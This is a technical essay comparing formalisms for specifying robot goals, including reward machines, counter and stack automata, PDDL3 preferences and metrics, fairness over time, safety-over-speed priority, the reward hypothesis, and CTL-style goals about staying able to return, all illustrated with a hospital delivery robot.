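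A reward machine can still make one fair policy optimal. If it gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot visits a different ward from last time, the best policy is to alternate. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes alternation as the trivial way to share advertising space equally between two companies. But the machine gives the order A, A, B, B a lower score than A, B, A, B, although both are balanced. It also doesn't reward catching up. If ward B is closed while the robot makes three visits to ward A, three visits to ward B in a row would restore the balance, but only the first would earn a reward.

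The proof also depends on runs having no length limit. If the robot makes at most 20 visits in a shift, ward A's lead is always between −20 and 20, so 41 memory states are enough. Classical PDDL can encode these states with six propositions.

### Allowing a small imbalance

Staff may not mind if one ward briefly has more visits than the other. An automaton can check that neither ward ever leads by more than k visits. It uses 2k + 1 memory states for the possible leads and one more for "failed". With k = 1, it accepts the order A, B, B, A and rejects A, A, B, B.

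LTLf can also express this rule, because the automaton does not need to count repetitions. Repeating a block that visits both wards equally often leaves the lead unchanged, unless the block breaks the rule. Repeating any other block eventually leads to "failed".

Finite memory is again not enough when the tolerance is a percentage, because the permitted lead grows without limit. If ward A's share of visits must stay between 40% and 60%, the permitted lead is 2 after 10 visits and 200 after 1,000.

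Another option is to restart the count every day, but then small imbalances can add up. If the robot makes 9 visits a day and ward A always gets the fifth, ward A is 365 visits ahead after a year. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, describe a similar effect when users share computing resources. Maximising the smallest share in each round separately can give users very different totals, even if their average demand is the same. Under their alternative, users who lend resources in early rounds get priority later to recoup them. If fairness is instead measured over a long period, it isn't guaranteed within shorter parts of that period, as *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) points out.

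### Counting visits in PDDL

With the numbers that PDDL2.1 introduced, a modeller can store the counts in the state:

```
(:functions (visits ?p - place))

; added to the effects of drive
(increase (visits ?to) 1)

(:goal (and (= (visits ward_a) (visits ward_b))
            (>= (visits ward_a) 1)))
```

The problem file sets all counts to 0 at the start. The last line of the goal excludes the plan in which the robot visits neither ward. A final-state goal now expresses instruction 5 for plans of any length, although the driving action again contains part of the instruction.

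Finding a plan is easy here, but no planner can decide for every planning problem with numbers whether a plan exists. This is because actions can increase, decrease and test several counters, and a machine with two counters can simulate any computer program.

### Reward machines with a counter or a stack

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. A transition can add a fixed number to a counter or subtract a fixed number from it, and it can depend on whether the counter is zero. For instruction 5, one counter can store the size of the lead, while the memory state records which ward is ahead. If the robot visits A, A, B, B, B, A, the counter goes through 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0. At the end of the shift, the machine gives a reward of 1 if the counter is zero.

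In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to observe the letter A a random number of times, then B and C once each, and then D as often as it had observed A. A single counting automaton worked for every number. Ordinary reward machines needed a separate machine for each number, with more memory states for larger numbers, and agents using them needed more practice in total. In another task, a robot had to collect a random amount of mail, make one coffee per item and deliver everything. The automaton for this task needed two counters and three memory states, besides those that end a run.

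The counter values are part of the state the agent learns about, so the learning problem still grows. With runs of 1,000 steps and two counters that rise by at most 1 per step, there can be about a million combinations of counter values for every pair of environment state and memory state. Bester and colleagues also limit the length of runs, and within that limit a sufficiently large ordinary reward machine could give the same rewards. The advantages of counters in these experiments are a shorter specification and faster learning.

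*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses a stack instead, a memory in which the machine adds and removes symbols only at the top. For instruction 5, each surplus visit to ward A can add an A to the stack, and each visit to ward B can remove one. If ward B is ahead, the stack contains B's.

The policy may not need the whole stack. If the top symbol is A, the robot should go to ward B next, however many A's are below it. Varricchione and colleagues therefore compare policies that use the entire stack with ones that use only the top k symbols. As a run gets longer, the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially, while the number of possible top symbols stays fixed.

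They tested this in mazes where an agent had to find a treasure and return by exactly the same path. The machine stores each move on the stack, and the top symbol shows which move to reverse next. The agent that used only this symbol learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares. The agent that used the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did an agent that combined a counting automaton with plain Q-learning. The counting automaton has to encode the whole path as a number, which can grow exponentially with the path's length. An agent that combined the same automaton with the learning method Bester and colleagues recommend never learned the task.

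Counters are sometimes a better choice than a stack. Two counters can check that three wards all got equally many visits, but one stack cannot. Varricchione and colleagues advise choosing between counters and a stack case by case.

### Reward machines with variables

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language that software engineers developed for checking programs while they run. Its specifications can store values in variables, so a rule can express "observe A n times, then B n times" for every n.

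In their main experiment, the agent read a number between 1 and 10 from the grid and later had to observe a letter that many times. Their method succeeded for all ten numbers. The counting automata failed above 3 because the researchers had defined events for them only up to 3, but this does show that a counting automaton needs a separate event for each number it may read. For the numbers that both could handle, the best learning method for counting automata was faster.

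Donnelly and colleagues also argue that counting automata need longer specifications for conditions such as "if A occurred at least M times", because the automata can only test whether a counter is zero. They estimate that the size grows in proportion to M. But a transition can add any fixed number to a counter, so an automaton can add M − 1 at the first A and subtract 1 at each later A until the counter is zero. After the first A, the counter is zero exactly when A has occurred at least M times, so one counter and a fixed number of memory states are enough.

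The variables can give the monitor infinitely many states, so ordinary tabular learning methods have no general guarantee of converging. The agent also needs to see the monitor's state. In a test with the number fixed at 1, agents that could see this state learned the task, but an earlier system that hid it failed to learn reliably.

### Equal at the end or equal throughout

So far, a shift has counted as fair if the totals match at the end. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) questions this with an example of 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Each country gets 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan country B gets nothing for the first two months.

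Alamdari and colleagues define a *status function*, which assigns each party a number based on the history so far, such as the number of doses it has received. Another function turns these numbers into a fairness score. *Long-term fairness* uses the status only at the end, *periodic fairness* at regular intervals, and *anytime fairness* after every step. *Bounded fairness* uses it whenever a chosen condition holds, for example after every million doses. Strict equality after every step is impossible, because the first visit or delivery puts one party ahead.

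Even a check after every step can miss something. Here are three ways to divide eight visits between the wards:

| Order of visits | Final lead | Largest lead | Ward A's visits above the average of the two wards, summed over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A A A B B B B | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| A B A B A B A B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A B B A A B B A | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the lead is never more than 1, but ward A is always the one ahead. In the third row, the wards share this advantage. A score can reflect this difference only if it depends on which ward was ahead, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest sums like those in the last column.

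They also prove a more general version of the limit on counting. Finite memory is enough to compute a status function if and only if the function has finitely many possible values and the histories that lead to each value form a regular language. Total visit counts don't meet this condition, although in practice a run may be short enough to store them.

One of their experiments simulates a shop that gives one doughnut per step to one of five customers, who are at the counter only some of the time. Over 100 steps, the agent that did best kept count of how many doughnuts each customer had received and also learned from simulated experiences with other totals. An agent with a recurrent neural network, which learns what to remember, did better than some of the agents with hand-designed memory.

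A robot that runs for years cannot store ever larger totals in a fixed amount of memory. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps memory bounded however long the robot runs. For example, if the robot multiplies the lead by 0.9 before each visit changes it by 1, the lead stays below 10. But the robot gradually forgets past neglect. After 44 further visits, an old imbalance has less than 1% of its original weight, so a ward that the robot neglected last year will get practically no extra visits now to make up for it.

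Cano and colleagues treat short-run and long-run fairness as separate requirements. In the hospital example, ward A's share of visits might have to stay between 40% and 60% after a starting period, and approach 50% in the long run. The first is a safety requirement and the second a liveness requirement. Suppose a program picks ward A only 30% of the time, and a controller can override its choices. If the controller steps in only when the next visit would push the share below 40%, it meets the first requirement but not the second, because the share stays near 40%.

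Their *energy shield* instead overrides choices at random, with a probability that grows as the share moves away from a chosen value. If this value and the rate at which the probability grows are chosen suitably, the share converges to 50% and stays within the short-run limits with high probability. The guarantees are weaker if the program's preferences change over time.

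## Preferences, priorities and degrees of success

Sometimes a robot can't do everything the staff ask. If the only open route to ward A leads through the isolation ward, the robot must either skip the delivery or break the ban on entering the isolation ward, and a goal that requires both delivery and compliance is false either way. Instruction 6, "be quick, but never at the cost of safety", addresses such conflicts by putting safety ahead of speed. To express it, a language must be able to rank plans that fall short in different ways.

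### Named preferences and a weighted metric

In PDDL3, a *preference* is a condition that the user would like a plan to satisfy but does not require. The user writes `(preference name condition)`, where the condition concerns the final state or the whole trajectory. A plan that violates a preference is still valid, but it may get a worse score. The expression `(is-violated name)` counts the violated preferences with that name. The user combines these counts into a *metric*, which the planner tries to minimise.

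Gerevini and Long give an example with weights of 10, 5 and 1:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (* 10 (is-violated p1))
                     (* 5 (is-violated p2))
                     (is-violated p3)))
```

In the hospital, `p1` could require the fridge to stay cold, `p2` a delivery to ward B, and `p3` a return to the charger at the end. A plan that violates `p1` and `p3` scores 10 + 1 = 11, and one that violates `p2` and `p3` scores 5 + 1 = 6, so the second plan is better.

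The position of "for all" changes what PDDL3 counts. Suppose a larger floor has ten wards, and the robot should call at each of them:

```
(preference visit_all
  (forall (?w - ward) (sometime (robot_at ?w))))

(forall (?w - ward)
  (preference visit_each (sometime (robot_at ?w))))
```

`visit_all` is a single preference about all ten wards, whereas `visit_each` names ten separate preferences, one per ward. If the robot misses three wards, `(is-violated visit_all)` is 1 and `(is-violated visit_each)` is 3. With `visit_all`, a robot that cannot reach one ward gains nothing by visiting the other nine. Gerevini and Long make the same point with the example of a group of tourists who should all see Paris.

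A preference can also be part of an action's preconditions, and each use of the action that violates it then counts separately. Such a preference can count warm steps, which an `always` preference cannot do. If every action has the precondition `(preference stay_cold (cold))`, then `(is-violated stay_cold)` is the number of actions the robot takes while the fridge is warm. As with memory propositions, the modeller has to edit every action.

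Several preferences together can represent degrees of success. In a shopping domain from the 2006 competition, a truck should store as much of each product as possible, up to level 4. Three preferences penalize stopping at level 1, 2 or 3 by 12, 10 or 8 points. Storing nothing violates all three, for a total penalty of 30. A user can also give the delivery three deadlines, at times 10, 20 and 40, with a one-point penalty for each that the robot misses.

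Planners need no special support for most of these preferences. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) translates those without clock times into ordinary planning with action costs. Each preference becomes an extra goal, which the planner achieves at the end of the plan with one of two actions. The first has zero cost and is available only if the plan satisfied the preference. The second is available only if the plan violated it, and its cost is the preference's weight. The action "give up on ward B", which let classical PDDL rank partial failures, worked in much the same way.

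### Quick, but never at the cost of safety

The simplest way to write instruction 6 makes safety a hard constraint and total time the metric. The planner then looks for the fastest safe plan. If there is none, however, the problem has no solution and the medicine stays in the pharmacy. Staff who would accept an unsafe delivery as a last resort can make safety a preference with a large weight:

```
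(:constraints (preference safe (always (not (robot_at iso)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 100 (is-violated safe)) (total-time)))
```

Suppose delivery through the isolation ward takes 20 time units and building work has made the safe route 150 units long. With a weight of 100, the unsafe plan scores 120 and the safe plan 150, so the robot drives through the isolation ward. A weight of 1,000 corrects this, but the robot will choose the unsafe plan again if the safe route takes more than 1,020 units. Gerevini and Long note that the weight has to exceed any time a plan could take, and that it may be impossible to determine such a value.

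For a single known problem, one can sometimes calculate a large enough weight. If every action takes one time unit and there are n propositions, the shortest safe plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions, because it never visits the same state twice. A weight of 2ⁿ therefore ensures that the best plan is safe whenever a safe plan exists. It still ranks some plans wrongly, because a safe plan that has enough unnecessary actions scores worse than an unsafe one.

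Gerevini and Long's solution is to put a bound on the time term instead:

```
(:metric minimize (+ (is-violated safe)
                     (- 1 (/ 1 (total-time)))))
```

| Plan | Time | Score with weight 100 | Score with bounded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the isolation ward | 20 | 120 | 1.95 |
| Safe detour | 150 | 150 | 0.993 |
| Much longer safe detour | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9999 |

If every plan takes at least one time unit, every safe plan now scores below 1 and every unsafe plan scores at least 1, so time matters only between plans that are equally safe. An unsafe plan that takes half a unit would score 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, better than any safe plan of more than one unit. Measuring time in smaller units avoids this problem.

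The bounded term also prevents a direct translation of this metric into action costs, because action costs add up over a plan and 1 − 1/time does not. With a planner that supports only action costs, the user can plan twice, first for the fewest violations and then for the shortest time with that number of violations.

Strict priority is easier to achieve between preferences that can only be satisfied or violated, because their total cost has a limit. In Rahmani and O'Kane's *Optimal temporal logic planning with cascading soft constraints*, the user lists n preferences in order of importance, and violating the i-th costs nⁿ⁻ⁱ. With three preferences the costs are 9, 3 and 1, so violating the most important one is worse than violating both of the others. In the paper's example, a robot patrols a kitchen and a bathroom for leaks. Its owner would like it to stay out of bedroom 1, stay out of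 bedroom 2, and fetch slippers before entering any bedroom. No patrol satisfies all three preferences. The best one fetches the slippers before passing through bedroom 2, at a cost of 3.

They define the cost of an endless patrol as the highest cost of any of its finite beginnings. This works for rules about what to avoid, but not for preferences that the robot can satisfy later. "Visit ward B at some point" is false at the start unless the robot begins there, so the patrol incurs the cost even if the robot visits ward B soon afterwards.

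### Conditions, grades and explicit priorities

Gerevini and Long left several features for later versions of PDDL3, including conditional preferences, priorities without numbers, and degrees of violation, such as how late a delivery is or how long the fridge is warm. *Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) describes a language called LPP, which adds conditional preferences and explicit priorities, and lets the user grade each alternative in a list from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst).

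They illustrate it with Claire, who is tired and wants dinner. For food, she gives spaghetti a grade of 0, pizza 0.4 and crêpes 0.5. For convenience, she gives a takeaway 0, cooking without leaving the house 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, and cooking after a trip to the shop 0.9. LPP offers several ways to combine the two grades:

| Plan | Food | Convenience | Rank with `lex` (food first) | Rank with `leximin` | Rank with `sum` |
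|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti in a restaurant | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 (tie) |
| Shop, then cook spaghetti | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Takeaway pizza | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cook crêpes at home | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 2 (tie) |

With `lex`, convenience matters only when plans have the same grade for food. With `leximin`, both preferences are equally important, and LPP compares the plans' better grades first. Elsewhere, "leximin" usually means comparing the worst grades first. That order would move the crêpes up to second place and the trip to the shop down to last.

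Instruction 6 becomes `lex(safe, quick)`, where `quick` grades deliveries within 10, 20 and 40 steps. The user doesn't need to find a weight. However, all deliveries after step 40 get the same grade, so the formula doesn't favour a faster delivery once the robot has missed the last deadline. A conditional preference such as "if the medicine is urgent, take the lift" counts as fully satisfied when the medicine is not urgent. LPP can also refer to actions, so it can express a preference against ramming doors without a memory proposition.

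### Formulas with more than two values

A single LTL formula cannot express degrees of success. If nothing happens by chance, it gives every policy a value of 0 or 1, so it cannot rank three policies from best to worst. In a random environment, the values can be probabilities such as 0.9, 0.5 and 0, but these measure how often the robot succeeds rather than how well.

Giving weights to several formulas creates more levels of success. PDDL3 metrics do this, as do reward machines compiled from a list of formulas. But k formulas can distinguish at most 2ᵏ kinds of trace, so no finite list can express "the sooner the better" for every possible delivery time.

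Quantitative temporal logics change the values themselves. In Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, the syntax is that of LTLf, but propositions and formulas have values from 0 to 1:

- The value of ¬φ is 1 minus the value of φ.
- The value of φ ∧ ψ is the lower of the two values.
- The value of Fφ is the highest value that φ has from now on.
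- The value of Gφ is the lowest value that φ has from now on.

For the fridge, `cold` could be 1 at 5 degrees or below and fall evenly to 0 at 9 degrees. If the fridge is at 5, 6, 7 and then 5 degrees, `cold` is 1, 0.75, 0.5 and then 1, so G `cold` is 0.5. If it reaches 8 degrees, G `cold` is 0.25. The value of G `cold` depends only on the warmest moment, so it reflects how warm the fridge gets but not how long it stays warm. Similarly, F `at_A` is 1 whether the robot arrives at step 5 or step 500. Adalat and Belardinelli leave operators that depend on time, such as "soon" and "almost always", for future work.

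Their main aim is faster learning, since an agent can improve gradually if it gets partial reward for partial success. They compared rewards from quantitative formulas, rewards from true-or-false formulas and hand-written rewards in 12 simulated environments, scoring each by the average degree of task completion over training. The quantitative formulas beat the true-or-false ones in 11. The largest gap was 95% against 5%, in a task where an arm with two joints has to swing upwards. The exception was a small grid world, where the quantitative formulas scored 59% against 62%, so the paper's statement that the quantitative version consistently matches or outperforms the other is slightly too strong. Hand-written rewards did best in 9 of the 12 environments.

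The method also lets safety formulas override all other rewards. Once the agent violates one, it receives zero or a fixed penalty at every step for the rest of the run. This is weaker than strict priority. If the robot receives zero after a violation, a 1% risk of entering the isolation ward lowers its expected reward by at most 1%, so a shortcut that raises the reward by 5% is still worth taking.

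The 2026 reward machines of Bozkurt and colleagues and the 2026 version of LTLf by Olivieri and colleagues, both described earlier, can also use measurements. Conditions in the LTLf version are still either true or false, though.

### One reward can only be a weighted sum

Reinforcement learning researchers often describe a task with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. Each policy has an expected discounted total for every reward, written J₁, …, Jₖ, and an objective is a rule that ranks policies by these totals. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward produces the same ranking as the rule, so does a weighted sum of the original rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. A Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule that is not equivalent to a weighted sum.

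The reason is that expected totals are linear. A policy's total under a Markov reward is the sum of each transition's reward times the expected discounted number of times the policy uses that transition. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the rule ranks them equally, so the single reward must give them the same total. A linear function that is fixed whenever J₁, …, Jₖ are fixed must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant.

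Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to several common rules, including strict priority, as in instruction 6. Suppose safety has weight w and speed has weight 1. A slow policy always takes the corridor, while a fast one gains 1 in speed but enters the isolation ward with probability ε. The weighted sum is higher for the fast policy whenever wε is below 1. Since a policy may choose its route at random, ε can be arbitrarily small, so no w is large enough to guarantee strict priority.

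This is a failure of the ranking test. In a single hospital with finitely many states and actions, a large enough w still makes the fastest of the safest policies optimal. Neufeld and colleagues relied on this when they computed penalties that put norms ahead of other rewards.

The second rule is to make the worst-off party as well off as possible. Suppose the robot visits one ward each day, choosing ward A with probability x and ward B otherwise. The less-visited ward gets the most expected visits when x = 1/2. A weighted sum of expected visits is w_A·x + w_B·(1 − x) per day, which is linear in x. Its maximum is at x = 0 or x = 1 unless the weights are equal, in which case every x scores the same, so no choice of weights makes x = 1/2 the unique best policy.

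A reward machine can use memory to rank all these policies correctly. If it gives a reward of 1 whenever today's ward differs from yesterday's, the expected reward per day is 2x(1 − x). But if policies may also use memory, strict alternation earns more reward than tossing a coin, although both give each ward about half of the visits.

Rewards cannot express thresholds either, for a similar reason. Suppose staff want the medicine to arrive with a probability of at least 90% and do not care about improvements beyond that. If the robot decides at random at the start whether to deliver, its expected total reward again changes linearly with the probability of delivery. If 92% and 98% tie, then 88%, which is below the threshold, must tie with them too. Rewards also cannot express "be as quick as possible, provided that safety reaches a certain level", unless all policies reach that level, none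 exceeds it, or the rewards for speed and safety rank policies in the same way.

### Aversion to risk

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The certain option is then worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble ½√11, about 1.66.

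Skalse and Abate prove that, if gamma is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a total that is always the square root of another Markov reward's total, except in trivial cases. If two Markov rewards put all sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one total equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Such a change never affects a choice between gambles. The theorem rules out all the standard risk-averse functions, including exponential, logarithmic and quadratic ones.

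The right choice can depend on what the robot has already earned. With the square root and no discounting, a robot that has earned nothing should take the certain 5. If it has already earned 16, the certain option is worth √21 ≈ 4.58 and the gamble ½(√27 + √16) ≈ 4.60, so it should gamble. A Markov reward cannot depend on the earlier 16, but the reward from a machine that records the running total can. Finite memory is enough if there are only finitely many possible totals, for example when the reward is the undiscounted number of deliveries in a shift of limited length.

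In some environments, each state can be reached in only one way, so the state determines the running total and a suitable Markov reward may exist. Skalse and Abate consider this of little use, because designing the reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same reward would not work in another one.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

In the comparison by Subramani and colleagues, one formalism is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every policy ranking that the other can, in every environment. They answer this question for all 289 ordered pairs of their 17 formalisms, considering only policies that depend on the current state. Some of the main differences are:

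| Ranking that somebody might want | Can express it | Cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance per step of driving to ward A is equally good, and no chance is worse | LTL, long-run averages | discounted Markov rewards and reward machines |
| Deliver, then stay on the charger, then park in the isolation ward, from best to worst | Markov rewards, long-run averages | LTL |
| Avoid the isolation ward on the first trip, when later behaviour is the same | LTL, discounted Markov rewards | long-run averages of Markov rewards |
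| A 50% chance of success is enough, and more is no better | a function applied to the expected total | any formalism that gives each trace a score and takes the average |
| Strict priority between two expected totals | several rewards with an arbitrary ranking rule | any formalism that gives each policy a single number |

The last row goes further than the weighted-sum theorem because it rules out every kind of numerical score. Suppose there is a fast policy and a slow one at every level of risk between 0 and 1. Under strict priority, both policies at one level must score higher than either policy at any higher level of risk. Each level therefore needs a separate interval on the number line. Each interval would contain a different fraction, but fractions can be arranged in a numbered list and the levels of risk cannot, so there are too many levels for the intervals to fit. PDDL3's bounded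 metric avoids this problem because it counts violations in whole numbers.

The most expressive formalism in the comparison is a complete ranking of all policies supplied by the user. It can express everything, but the user must already have solved the problem to write it down. Other highly expressive formalisms need unrealistic resources. One allows a separate reward for every conceivable transition, which means 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 rewards for 6 places and 4 actions. Another is highly expressive only because it can encode an entire infinite trace in the digits of one number, but a computer can store only finitely many digits.

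Subramani and colleagues prove these results about expressiveness, but their conclusion that no formalism is both highly expressive and easy to optimise is less certain, because they did not systematically study how hard each one is to optimise. Skalse and Abate are more hopeful about particular objectives. They point to existing algorithms for strict priority and for constraints, and suggest that a learner could follow the gradient of any objective that changes smoothly with the totals. The order of the 17 formalisms changes if policies may use memory. For example, reward machines can then distinguish policies that some formalisms near the top cannot.

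### When a reward is enough

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* states that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals this is true of. They represent a goal as a preference between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to finite histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

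| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. |
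| Temporal indifference | Adding the same first step to A and B multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. |

The first four axioms, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, guarantee that each history has a utility and that expected utility ranks the lotteries. The fifth makes the reward Markov, because it implies that a step t followed by a history h has utility r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where u(h) is the utility of h.

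The discount factor γ(t) can differ from step to step, so the theorem covers more than ordinary discounted rewards. For "reach ward A", the step that arrives there can have a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, while every other step has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1. Trying the door that works half the time then has a value of 0.5. Waiting for the lift, which comes with probability 0.001 per step, has a value of 1 − 0.999ⁿ after n steps, which exceeds 0.5 from step 693 on. Bowling and colleagues prefer whichever policy stays ahead from some step on, so the robot correctly waits for the lift.

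There would be little need for more expressive languages if the axioms described every sensible goal, a doubt that Subramani and colleagues raise about their own results. The intentions that violate the axioms therefore need to be checked one by one to see whether they are sensible.

The newspapers-and-tea task violates only temporal indifference, because the first offer reverses the preference for the second. The task is reasonable, and adding the first offer to the state solves the problem. The same is true of risk aversion based on the square root of the total.

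A penalty for variance is harder to defend. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. In the hospital, this would mean skipping the second delivery because the first succeeded. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to temporal indifference, but the penalty also violates independence, because it can rank an even chance of 1 or 2 below a certain 1 even though it ranks a certain 2 above a certain 1.

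Limits on average risk violate independence as well. Suppose staff want the fastest policy with at most a 10% risk of entering the isolation ward:

| Option | Average time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 30 minutes | 0% |
| Shortcut | 10 minutes | 20% |
| Long detour | 60 minutes | 0% |
| Coin toss between corridor and detour | 45 minutes | 0% |
| Coin toss between shortcut and detour | 35 minutes | 10% |

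The corridor is better than the shortcut, which exceeds the limit. But mixing each with the detour reverses their order. For a single trip this is odd, because half the time the robot takes a route that the staff rejected. Over a year of trips, it can make sense to accept a limited amount of risk where it saves the most time. Staff could then limit the actual number of entries per year, which is a condition on histories and does not conflict with independence.

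Concern for the worst-off can also conflict with independence, this time with good reason. If two wards need the only kit, many people consider a coin toss fairer than simply giving the kit to ward A or ward B. But if giving it to A and giving it to B are equally good, independence requires the coin toss to be no better than either. The usual solution is to treat the method of choosing as part of the history, with a proposition such as `drawn_by_lot`.

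Strict priority violates continuity. If the options are a fast safe trip, a slow safe trip and a trip through the isolation ward, even a one-in-a-billion chance of entering the ward makes a fast trip worse than the slow safe one, so no mixture of the fast safe trip and the ward trip is exactly as good as the slow safe trip. This is reasonable if safety is a yes-or-no property of a plan, as it is in PDDL. In a building where every trip carries some risk, two policies almost never have exactly the same risk, so speed almost never affects the choice. A robot that follows the rule literally would stay on its charger if that lowered the risk at all. Staff who say "never at the cost of safety" about such a building more likely mean a maximum acceptable risk, or a very large penalty for each entry, which a weighted sum can express.

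## Goals about what could happen, not only what does

A robot that stands in ward A all day with an open door behind it obeys instruction 7, "always stay able to get back to the charger", even though it never goes back. The formula GF `at_charger` is stronger because it requires the robot to keep returning. A robot that satisfies the formula is always able to get back, but it also makes trips that the instruction doesn't require.

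Tripakis (2019), in *Temporal logic, CTL*, gives a similar example, "it is possible to recover from any fault". One run is not enough to determine whether a system has this property, because the system may have it even if that run stays in a faulty state forever.

### The same run in two buildings

Suppose the charger is next to ward A, with a door between them that opens from both sides in hospital 1 but locks behind the robot in hospital 2. The policy "drive to ward A and stay there" produces the same trace in both hospitals, with `at_charger` in the first state and `at_A` in all later ones. Instruction 7 permits this policy in hospital 1 and forbids it in hospital 2. An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it has the same truth value in both hospitals. PDDL3 constraints and final-state goals have the same problem.

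A reward machine can't express this kind of goal either. Suppose the staff want the robot to wait in ward A if it can get back from there, and otherwise to stay on its charger. The policies "drive to ward A and stay" and "never leave the charger" each produce the same trace in both hospitals, so a reward machine gives each policy the same total in hospital 2 as in hospital 1. But the staff rank the two policies in the opposite order in hospital 2.

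Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, give a proof about whole systems. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do, so removing some of its possible behaviours never makes a true formula false. Their theorem concerns the simpler statement "it is possible to reach P", but their two-state system also works for instruction 7:

1. The robot starts in ward A. At each step it can stay there or move to the charger, where it then remains. It is always able to reach the charger.
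2. Suppose an LTL formula φ expresses "always able to reach the charger". Then φ is true of every trace of this system, including the one in which the robot stays in ward A forever.
3. Now brick up the way to the charger. The only remaining trace is the one in which the robot stays in ward A forever, so φ is still true of the system.
4. But the robot can no longer reach the charger, so φ does not express the instruction.

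Even the complete set of a system's traces may not determine whether a given state always remains reachable. Lecture slides from ENS Paris-Saclay show two models that satisfy the same LTL formulas, although a certain state always remains reachable in only one of them. Suppose a hospital robot can leave its charger for the corridor, where it can wait or turn back. A second building also has a stretch of corridor behind a one-way door, and the same propositions are true on both sides of the door. A run in which the robot gets stuck behind the door has the same trace as one in which it waits in the ordinary corridor forever. The two buildings therefore have the same traces, but only the second can trap the robot.

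### Branching time

*Computation tree logic* (CTL) treats the possible futures of a state as a tree. Each temporal operator comes directly after a path quantifier, which is either A ("on all paths") or E ("on some path"). Instruction 7 becomes

AG EF `at_charger`.

In words, from every reachable state, some path leads to the charger. Course slides by Farzan (2020), *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, quote a textbook that formalises "it is always possible to return to the initial state" in the same way.

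A program can check the formula by working backwards. It starts a list with the charger and keeps adding places from which one move leads to a place already on the list. On the hospital floor, it adds the corridor first, then the pharmacy and both wards, and finally the isolation ward. Every place is now on the list, so the formula is true. If the isolation ward's doors open only from the outside, the program never adds that ward, and the formula is false because the robot could drive in and be unable to leave.

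LTL can also express some intentions that CTL cannot. Emerson and Halpern's results imply that one of these is "in every run, the fridge is cold from some point on", which is FG `cold` in LTL. They define a larger logic, CTL\*, in which A and E can precede any LTL formula, so it can express both intentions.

### Whose ability?

AG EF `at_charger` is a statement about the building, so if the building contains a trap, the formula is false even for a robot whose policy never takes it there. *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies* (Baral and Zhao, 2006) separates what is possible in the building from what the robot's policy does. Its quantifiers A_π and E_π cover only the paths that the current policy can produce. Another quantifier, EP, means "there is a policy such that", and any A_π or E_π after it refers to that new policy.

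| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AG EF `at_charger` | Wherever the robot could go in this building, some sequence of actions and outcomes leads to the charger. |
| A_π G EF `at_charger` | The same is true wherever the robot's policy may take it. |
| A_π G E_π F `at_charger` | Wherever the policy may take the robot, the same policy may still bring it to the charger. |
| A_π G EP A_π F `at_charger` | Wherever the policy may take the robot, it could switch to a policy that guarantees reaching the charger. |

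The third formula describes strong cyclic solutions, which keep success possible at every point. A robot that waits in ward A beside an open door satisfies the second and fourth formulas but not the third, because its policy never takes it back. If the robot's only way back is a lift that may never come, the robot satisfies the second formula but not the fourth. For instruction 7, the staff probably want the fourth, or a weaker version that also holds if the lift is very likely to come.

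Baral and Zhao prove that quantifying over policies makes it possible to express goals that could not be expressed before. Suppose the staff tell a robot in ward A: "If you can guarantee getting back, do so. Otherwise, keep it possible." One building has only an unreliable lift, while another also has a ramp that always works. Taking the lift is acceptable only in the first building. But the ramp adds no new path between places, since the lift can already take the robot to the charger in one step. Any formula that uses only A, E, A_π and E_π therefore has the same value for the lift policy in both buildings. A formula that uses EP can also express whether a better policy exists.

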